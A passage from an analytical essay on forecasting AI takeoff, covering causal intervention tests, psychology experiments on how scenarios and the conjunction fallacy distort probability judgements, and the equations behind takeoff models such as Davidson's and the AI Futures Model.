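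No takeoff has happened, so there is no actual sequence of events to explain. A scenario can only show how takeoff could happen, which rebuts the claim that it is impossible but not the claim that it is unlikely. Forecasters can assess a claim about a robust process in advance because the claim doesn't depend on which route events take. To do so, they need evidence about many routes. Thousands of model runs provide many routes, but they all use the same equations, so an outcome that appears in nearly every run may be robust only within the model.

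### The intervention test

The philosopher James Woodward offers a test for causes that works for past and future events alike. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if there is some way of intervening on X that would change Y, or its probability, under the right background conditions. The intervention must not affect Y by any other route. A falling barometer reading precedes storms, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring one on, so the reading is not a cause. For an event that either happens or doesn't, we can write:

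effect of X on Y = P(Y if someone brings X about) − P(Y if someone prevents X)

A forecaster has to estimate how likely an outcome is both with and without a given event, whereas a historian already knows what followed the event and has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Takeoff happens at most once, so nobody will observe both results, but researchers can test some of the causal links separately. For instance, they could give AI coding tools to a random half of a group of programmers and compare how much work each half completes.

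The test can give a very different answer from a count of how often an event appears in stories. Suppose AI research automation happens with probability 0.9. Superintelligence arrives by 2050 with probability 0.70 if automation happens and 0.62 if someone prevents it, because human researchers would often get there anyway. These numbers are invented, and for now assume that the 0.62 also holds if automation fails to happen without anyone preventing it. Then

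P(superintelligence) = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.692

share of paths to superintelligence with automation = 0.63 / 0.692 ≈ 91%

Automation occurs in about nine out of ten futures where superintelligence arrives by 2050, and in 88% of those where it does not. Most true stories of superintelligence would therefore include automation, but mainly because automation is likely in any case. Preventing it would lower the probability of superintelligence only from 0.69 to 0.62.

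An event that is rare in these stories can also have a large effect. Suppose a lasting international halt to AI development has a 10% chance, and superintelligence by 2050 has a 15% chance with the halt and a 75% chance without it. The overall probability is again 69%.

| Event | Chance it happens | Share of paths to superintelligence that include it | Effect of intervening on the chance of superintelligence |
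|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 90% | 91% | Preventing it: 69% → 62% |
| Lasting international halt | 10% | 2% | Bringing it about: 69% → 15% |

A scenario writer who works backwards from superintelligence would almost always include automation but almost never include the halt. Yet a government trying to change the outcome would have far more effect by arranging the halt.

Comparing futures that contain an event with futures that don't can also mislead if the event and the outcome share a cause. In a modified version of the example, AI research is too hard to automate in 10% of futures, and superintelligence by 2050 has only a 20% chance in them for the same reason. In the other 90%, the chance is 70% if AI research is automated, as it will be unless a government prevents it, and about 67% if a government does. Superintelligence is therefore 50 percentage points more likely in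 futures with automation than in those without, but a government ban would lower its overall probability only from 65% to 62%. Most of the gap comes from how hard the research is, which a ban doesn't change.

Automation may still drive a different outcome. In the original example, takeoff might have a 30% chance of lasting under a year if automation happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Preventing automation would then lower the chance of such a fast takeoff from about 27% to 2%, even though it would have little effect on whether superintelligence arrives by 2050. Anyone who calls a link a driver therefore has to say which outcome it drives. Modelers can run the intervention test inside a model by changing one input, a method called sensitivity analysis, but the result holds for the world only if the model's causal links are right.

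### Order, decisions and responses

Currie and Sterelny defend narrative for reasons other than its emotional appeal. They think formal models are good at isolating a few factors and measuring their relative importance, but less good at representing how background conditions change as events unfold. Narratives can trace those changes, though less precisely.

Currie and Sterelny's example is a book on the evolution of human cooperation by Sam Bowles and Herb Gintis, who model features such as punishment and social norms separately. Currie and Sterelny admire the work and think a single model of everything would be unworkable. In the model of punishment, people punish freeloaders only when enough others nearby are willing to join in, which keeps the burden on each of them low. The model works by itself, but Currie and Sterelny find a problem when they try to place it in a sequence. If punishment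 made cooperation possible, it must have come early. But people would first have needed to be able to signal that they were willing to punish, judge how many others were, and act together. These abilities probably evolved only in groups that already cooperated a good deal.

Separate forecasts about AI could hide a similar problem. Suppose one model correctly predicts when AI tools will make data centres very hard to break into, and another correctly predicts when a model's weights will become worth a major theft. If the weights become valuable a year before the tools are ready, a theft could succeed during that year. A writer who has to date both events is likely to notice the gap. A single model that tracked both would also show it, and the AI Futures Model already tracks several quantities through time. But modelers have to decide in advance which quantities to include, whereas a writer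 can notice a problem with the order of events while working out what happens next.

Putting events in order also rules out many stories. In discussing how life returned to the island of Krakatoa after the 1883 eruption, Currie and Sterelny note that plant-eating animals could not have come before plants, and that every early arrival needed a way to get there from nearby. Histories must also fit evidence such as fossils and documents. A takeoff scenario has no evidence from its own period to fit, and nobody knows much about how governments behave when AI can outperform their advisers. This leaves scenario writers with far more coherent stories to choose from than historians have. Currie and Sterelny defend speculation when it leads researchers to new evidence. Scenario writers can meet that standard by naming the evidence to look for as the scenario's dates approach.

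A story can also describe a decision from the point of view of the people who have to make it. A model could give a 50% chance that a committee votes to halt development, but a reader couldn't tell from that number what evidence of misalignment the members have seen, how long they have to decide, or whether they think a rival would stop too. Someone preparing for such a vote needs to think about all three, and a writer has to specify them to make the scene believable.

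Stories are also good at showing how people respond to one another. Hempel cites the historian Arnold Toynbee, who asked why Alexandria's main maternity hospital in 1839 was inside a naval arsenal. Egypt's governor wanted to build modern warships there and advertised for Western experts. The experts would not come without their families and proper medical care, so the governor hired Western doctors too. The doctors had time to spare and decided to treat local people, starting with maternity care. A forecaster could not have predicted the hospital by extending a trend in Egyptian naval spending.

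Toynbee called the result "inevitable". Hempel objects that one step leads to the next only if people with such motives generally act in such ways. A forecaster in Alexandria who thought through everyone's motives might have foreseen that a hospital was possible, but would still have needed to estimate how often doctors with spare time open a hospital.

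## Experiments on how stories affect forecasts

Velleman used examples to warn that readers can mistake a satisfying story for an explanation. Psychologists have measured a similar effect by giving one group of people a story and another only a question, then comparing the probabilities that each group states. Fewer experiments have tested whether people forecast more accurately with a story than without one.

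### Adding a cause

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. By the conjunction rule, the suspension alone must be at least as likely, but the group given the longer story estimated a probability more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found smaller gaps for two other outcomes, one of which they tested with 245 students in Canada.

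| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

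These are geometric means, which suit estimates that range from under 0.01% to over 50%.

The causal link seems to matter more than the extra detail. In another experiment, 58% of students thought it more probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the corresponding mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to occur, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. A reader of AI 2027 who thinks a theft of model weights would speed up the race could easily overestimate the probability that both happen.

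Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above drug addiction. Among students whose version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes murders for any other reason, but it gave students a reason they might not have thought of. Scenario writers give motives to governments, companies and AIs throughout their stories.

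The Istanbul result shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. No forecaster saw both versions, and some of those who answered the bare question may not have thought of Poland. If so, the story described a route they had missed, which is what scenario writers hope to do. The estimates were also tiny, 0.14% without the story and 0.47% with it, a gap of a third of a percentage point. The experiment doesn't show how far a story would move someone who already puts an outcome at 30%.

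### Whether the wording is to blame

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear protests. Between 80% and 90% of participants judged that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

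Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many of these people were not judging probability in the mathematical sense. In everyday language, "probable" can also mean plausible or credible. People who assume the experimenter described Linda for a reason will choose a meaning that makes the description relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word "probability" in the Linda problem to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation.

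Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked for counts instead of probabilities. They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When they asked instead for the *probability* that one of the 200 women, chosen at random, fitted each description, 16 of 24 students broke the rule, so mentioning 200 women was not enough by itself to prevent the error.

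Some people who call AI 2027 "likely" may therefore mean only that they find it credible. Asking for a number reduces the risk of this misunderstanding but doesn't remove it, because the 16 students who broke the rule also gave numbers.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that students who estimate both numbers can see that one group of women contains the other. When they asked separate groups of participants, the effect returned even though the questions asked for frequencies. Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either category, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In Hertwig's test, students estimated on average that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125.

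The two sides then designed experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported them in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of several descriptions. Hertwig expected the wording "bank tellers *and are* feminists" to remove the ambiguity and therefore the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain. The table gives the students' average estimates and those of 1,032 online participants in a replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

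| Experiment | Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | Tellers "and" feminists | Tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

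Hertwig's prediction held only in experiment 2, where students had no other category to compare. The replication tested the same situation with far more people and found the effect with both phrases, so an ambiguous "and" can't be the whole explanation. But the effect doesn't appear with every story. When the replication described James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, participants estimated that 18 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were both Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the rule.

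Both sides agree that people make fewer of these mistakes when they judge the broader and narrower categories together in terms of frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman found another aid in 1983. When students estimated what percentage of men had had heart attacks and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% broke the rule. The share fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Forecasters can do the same by writing down the probability of superintelligence by 2030, the probability of a theft of model weights, and then the probability of both, which a story alone doesn't prompt readers to do.

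### Imagining an outcome and its alternatives

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed plot. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the other group did.

Explaining how an outcome might come about has a similar effect. In a 1991 review of such experiments, the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people temporarily treat an outcome as true in order to explain or imagine it. They then interpret the evidence on that assumption and look for more evidence that fits, which makes them more confident in the outcome.

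If Koehler is right, scenario writers are at risk as well as readers, because they spend months explaining one outcome. The AI 2027 team offers little evidence of this, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later during the writing. Writing the scenario could still have made that shift smaller, but nobody can check that without a similar group of forecasters who didn't write a story.

Koehler's account also suggests that people can reduce the bias by explaining another outcome as well. The psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested this in three experiments published in 1995. Participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two reduced the bias, even when the two outcomes were not opposites, because participants then considered further possibilities on their own. This worked only when the alternative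 was plausible.

AI 2027 has two endings that differ on whether humans keep control, but both follow the same takeoff in 2027. Readers who take both seriously still haven't considered an alternative for how fast AI improves. Hirt and Markman's results suggest that a plausible story of a slow takeoff would do more than the second ending to correct overconfidence about speed.

Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, reported in 1993 that building several scenarios could make people less overconfident about uncertain quantities by leading them to give wider ranges. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a 2000 study in which people predicting how long a task would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones.

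### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

The experiments that most resemble a takeoff forecast come from the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' predictions for almost 20 years for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and are quicker to see the case for other outcomes. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book. After a surprise, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. This supports Yudkowsky's point that people adjust too little to surprises, even ones they see happen.

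Tetlock gave some of the experts a scenario exercise on whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1.0. Tetlock then split the question into many more specific possibilities, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. Only one of these could happen, so the probabilities should still have added up to no more than 1.0, but the experts' added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

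*Mind Wide Open*, an essay on Tetlock's results, adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Tetlock's explanation is that thinking about one vivid, plausible path makes it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind. Hedgehogs were partly protected because they readily dismissed odd possibilities, so the exercise did the least to open their minds, although they needed it most.

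Forecasters commonly fix an excess like this by scaling the probabilities down until they add up to one. Tetlock's experts did this, but the foxes' accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A forecaster gives Canada a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of holding together, then imagines four ways it could break up, giving each 20%, and two ways it could hold together, giving each 39%. These add up to 158%, and scaling them down to 100% makes the probability of a break-up about 51%, although the forecaster has learned nothing about Canada. Because Canada held together, the forecaster's Brier score for a break-up worsens from 0.09 to 0.26.

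In this example, the break-up gets a higher probability simply because the forecaster wrote out more ways for it to happen. Someone who lists six routes to a fast takeoff and one to a slow takeoff could make the same mistake, and the final probabilities would still look consistent. A Monte Carlo model avoids this error because each run has exactly one outcome, so the shares of runs always add up to 100%, however many routes lead to each outcome. The error could still affect the probabilities that forecasters choose as inputs, or the adjustments they make by judgement afterwards.

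Tetlock's experts answered a survey with little at stake, and according to the review, many of their judgements were probably made with little thought. A team that works on one question for months would probably notice if its probabilities added up to 209%, but after scaling them down to total 100%, it might not notice that they favoured the outcome it had described in most detail.

### Best-case and worst-case scenarios

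Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal tested how scenarios affect forecast accuracy. They gave 68 business students graphs showing 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast demand in week 21. One group saw only the graphs. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, with events such as good reviews or a dispute with a supplier. A third group read more strongly worded versions. Unknown to the students, demand for every product varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast.

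Students without scenarios missed this figure by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. Standard forecasting software, using only the past data, missed by 10.7.

The scenarios also led to worse decisions. Students chose how many units of each product to make, up to a total of 750. Those without scenarios would have sold an average of 665 units, compared with 628 for those given mild scenarios and 643 for those given strong ones. Goodwin and colleagues then recalculated the plans using the software's forecasts instead of the students'. The groups no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the poorer forecasts had caused the poorer decisions.

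Each student had read both a good and a bad scenario, and students seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest week's demand. In effect, the scenarios gave them a reason to treat random changes as real ones. In the steadier series, for each unit by which the latest week's demand was above or below average, students moved their forecasts about 1.06 units in the same direction without scenarios and about 1.52 units with them.

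The scenarios also did not make students less overconfident. Students stated how likely demand was to fall within 5% of their forecast, and Goodwin and colleagues used this to calculate how much variation the students expected. All but 6 of the 408 estimates of variation were too low, and reading scenarios made no significant difference. Yet the students who read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. People's reports that a scenario helped them forecast are therefore weak evidence that it did.

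The scenarios in this experiment contained no information about week 21, so they could only make the forecasts worse. A scenario based on real knowledge might do better. Still, takeoff forecasters could make the same mistake as the students. After an unusually large jump in AI time horizons, they may find a fast scenario more convincing and a slow one less so, before they know whether the jump will last. Unlike in the experiment, though, some jumps in AI progress are real changes of trend, so reacting to them isn't always a mistake.

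### Scenarios as advice, and opposite scenarios

Companies often pair a model's forecast with a scenario, much as the AI Futures Project does. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave participants past data and a model's forecast, together with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. They then made forecasts individually and in groups. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios made people more confident in the ranges they gave. A 1987 experiment by Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol found that scenarios also made people more confident in their single-number sales forecasts, but did not make those forecasts more accurate.

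Reading two opposite scenarios can also make people's forecasts for each one more extreme. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to assume that a particular scenario would come true and then forecast product demand or a stock market index. In both experiments, people who had read both the best-case and worst-case scenarios forecast higher values for the good one and lower values for the bad one than people who had read only one, and they were more confident. In principle, reading about the worst case shouldn't affect a forecast that assumes the best case, because the two scenarios describe different possible worlds.

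This contrast effect could matter for AI 2027's two endings. When estimating the chance that humans keep control if the company slows down, readers who have also read the "race" ending may give a higher number than those who have not. Nobody has tested this with AI 2027, but if it holds, readers would overestimate how much depends on the committee's vote.

These results seem to conflict with Hirt and Markman's finding that explaining an alternative reduces bias, but the experiments differed in at least two ways. Hirt and Markman's participants judged how likely an outcome was, whereas participants in the contrast experiments took a scenario as given and forecast what would happen within it. Hirt and Markman's participants also had to produce explanations themselves, while those in the contrast experiments read scenarios that someone else had written. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal think this second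 difference may be important, and point to research in which people who wrote their own scenarios were less overconfident.

### Forecasters who write their own scenarios

In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues studied people who wrote their own scenarios. In December 2015 they asked 40 students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to describe what might happen over the next six months. The government made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check what the students had written.

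The students produced 135 scenarios, and the researchers rated 98.5% of them highly coherent. The students had not been asked for forecasts, but their first scenarios alone contained 176, and 44% of these came true within the six months. Students who made more forecasts were neither more nor less accurate. A scenario without contradictions can evidently still contain more wrong forecasts than right ones.

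Wicke and colleagues conclude that brainstorming scenarios is a reasonable way to forecast such a crisis, but their experiment can't establish this. It had no comparison group that made forecasts without scenarios. The students also didn't give probabilities, so it is hard to know what success rate to expect. A rate of 44% would be poor for forecasts as safe as "other countries will help Syria" but impressive for a list of surprises. Nearly four fifths of the forecasts were general rather than specific. The researchers also scored strictly, counting a forecast as wrong if they found no reliable report that it had come true.

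Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large study in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events. According to *Better forecasting*, the project trained some volunteers in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios, for less than an hour a year. Wicke and colleagues cite two studies, from 2014 and 2016, in which scenario training significantly improved Brier scores.

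However, this training covered much more than storytelling. It taught volunteers to question assumptions, identify causal drivers, consider best and worst cases, avoid predicting too much change, and make the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, the check that Tetlock's experts failed. The studies show that people can learn to use scenarios without becoming less accurate, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the scenarios.

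### Language models that forecast through a story

Researchers have also asked language models to forecast by telling stories. In 2023, the economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on events from 2022, after the models' training data ended in September 2021. They asked for some predictions directly, and in other prompts told the model to write a scene set after the event, such as a family watching the Academy Awards or the chair of the US Federal Reserve looking back on a year of inflation. They ran each prompt 100 times and took the forecasts from the answers.

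In their 2024 paper, Pham and Cunningham report that GPT-4 was considerably more accurate when it made predictions in stories, especially about the major Academy Awards. This may be because its training discouraged firm predictions, and fiction gave it a way to make them. A hundred answers about the same award show how consistently GPT-4 names a winner, but they test its accuracy on one question. The evidence for its accuracy across questions comes from only a handful of awards and economic series.

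In 2025, the economist Janna Lu tested newer models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models did worse when they forecast through a fictional story than when they answered directly. Lu's result deserves more weight than the earlier one because it covers many more unrelated events. Models have improved greatly since both experiments, so we can't infer much from either about how a story prompt would affect the best models of late 2026.

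The experiments on models also address a narrower question than those on people. A prompt may improve a model's answer only by drawing out information the model already had. A better answer doesn't show that the events in the story are likely, or that a person who reads the story will forecast better.

### Expert teams and events without precedent

Expertise doesn't seem to stop stories from affecting the probabilities people state. Professional forecasters in Istanbul showed the conjunction effect, and in Tetlock's exercise the specialists among the foxes did worst. These results probably apply to takeoff forecasters too, at least when they answer quickly and alone.

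Working as a team over many months could reduce some of these errors. Team members can estimate the probability of an ending with and without its supposed causes, check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, and ask a colleague to write a plausible alternative. The experiments give some support to each of these steps, but none tested a team that had spent a year on one scenario. Most readers of a published scenario won't take these steps, so the Istanbul and Linda results probably apply more strongly to them than to the team that wrote it.

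The demand experiments are harder to apply to takeoff. Students had 20 past observations of the thing they were forecasting, and anyone could have checked the answer a week later. Takeoff forecasters have neither advantage, so we can learn little about takeoff forecasts from the size of the students' errors, even if people tend to believe the story that matches the latest news.

Longer-range forecasts by experts are a partial substitute. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on some questions. But the study chose slow changes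 of kinds that had happened before, whereas a takeoff would be fast and has no precedent.

Researchers could test how a story changes experts' takeoff probabilities, although they can't run a controlled experiment on whether it makes those forecasts more accurate. For example, they could randomly assign AI researchers to read AI 2027, to read a plain list of its causal claims, or to read neither, and then ask all of them for probabilities of a fast, slow or stalled takeoff. If the story raised the probability of a fast takeoff much more than the list did, the difference would come from how the story was told and not from its claims. The same AI researchers could also forecast AI progress over the following year, and the results would show whether the story had made those shorter-term forecasts more or less accurate.

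## How takeoff models compute a forecast and rank its causes

The probability that a takeoff model assigns to an outcome depends on the model's equations and on the ranges that forecasters choose for the inputs, so vivid writing can't raise it. Much of the structure of current models comes from one that Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy.

### Effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do

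Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If algorithms from 2025 need only a tenth of the computation that algorithms from 2020 needed for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run,

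effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible. In a simple calculation that assumes AI doesn't speed up progress, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so covering the gap takes about eight years.

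AI that does research shortens this. If AI automates half of the research tasks and at least matches human output on them, researchers can spend all their time on the other half, and total output doubles. In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*), which is 4 for three quarters of the tasks and 100 for 99%. Output rises further if plentiful AI labour on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human labour on others. Under Davidson's best guess, automating half the tasks could multiply output by at most 8.

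At each time step, the model calculates effective compute, the share of tasks that AI can do at that level, and how much research people and AI complete together. That research improves software and hardware for the next step. Spending also grows, and is assumed to grow much faster after investors "wake up", which happens once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. With best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about five years. Over 10,000 runs with varied inputs, the median is 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

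### When research keeps speeding up

Once AI does all the research, progress could get faster and faster or gradually slow down. Economists' models of research suggest a simple equation for this. If *S* is the level of software and *R* is research effort,

growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ sets how strongly extra research effort raises growth, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

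Suppose the hardware is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The equation then becomes

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

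| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 7.6 years |

With λ at 1.2, the equation gives an infinite level of software after about 23 months. That can't happen, so modelers add a ceiling. In Davidson and Tom Houlden's model for the research organisation Forethought, progress slows as software approaches its physical limits.

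Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also estimates the ratio λ/β, putting it between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2. It gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. The 60% follows almost entirely from the range, so it is best checked against the evidence for the two endpoints. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, and 58% of the distance from 0.4 to 3.6 on that scale lies above 1. If they had chosen 0.2 as the lower end, the probability of acceleration would have been 44%.

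The AI Futures Project includes a similar test in its AI Futures Model, but bases it on research taste. The test is whether AI progress would accelerate after full research automation if only research taste improved, with computing power and coding ability held fixed. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, progress accelerated in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling of the AI's speedup to research took 20% longer than the last.

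A median below the threshold doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because computing power will also grow. METR built a simpler version of the model with 8 inputs instead of 33. In its sample runs, software grows more slowly than an exponential curve, but the median date for automating 99% of AI research is still mid-2032. Computing power keeps growing in these runs, and METR finds that this adds more to research output than labour growth does.

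### Whether experiments hold research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding more researchers on the same chips achieves little, which means that λ is low. How low depends on how a modeler combines labour *L* with computing power for experiments *C*. One common formula, with equal weights, is

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

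The parameter ρ measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, *R* = √(*L* × *C*). Negative values make labour and computing power complements, so a shortage of either holds research back. The AI Futures Project's median for ρ is −0.15. The table shows how much research output rises if labour increases while computing power stays the same.

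| Increase in labour | Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | Slight complements (ρ = −0.15) | Strong complements (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 6.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 46-fold | 2.0-fold |

For a tenfold increase, researchers would struggle to tell the first two formulas apart with any realistic data, but for a millionfold increase the results differ by a factor of more than 20. This doubt about whether the equations have the right form is called structural uncertainty. The AI Futures team rejected Cobb–Douglas because it implies that unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed amount of labour. METR finds this less implausible and uses Cobb–Douglas. It adds that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period its model covers, so the choice of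 formula makes little difference there. The choice could matter far more for the later stages of takeoff.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers to produce this result. Some progress comes from bigger training runs rather than better software, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas column, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress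 also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

If these figures are roughly right, they count against the strong-complements column, where no amount of labour could make research more than twice as productive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A lack of bottlenecks so far would also tell us little about takeoff, because the table shows that a formula can let research go smoothly with ten times the labour but limit research with a million times the labour to a small fraction of what another formula allows.

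### The AI Futures Model and its anchors

The AI Futures Model divides research into coding and research taste, which improve at different rates. In the first stage, AI automates coding, so the company developing it can set up experiments faster. In the second, AI improves at research taste until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore come mainly from improvements in taste, which let the company learn more from each experiment.

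To date the first stage, the team estimates how much effective compute it takes to build an Automated Coder (AC). In December 2025 it did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length that the forecaster judged sufficient for AC. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised these inputs in April. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon required for AC from three years to one, at an 80% success rate. Lifland chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. New test results and these revisions moved Lifland's median for AC from early 2032 to mid-2030.

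In August the team added two more anchors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Their new anchors are AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift, and give a simple version of the calculation in which uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

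months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for AC and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each, so the anchors are not independent. The agreement also concerns only the date of AC, so it doesn't support the equations for what happens afterwards, which determine the speed of takeoff.

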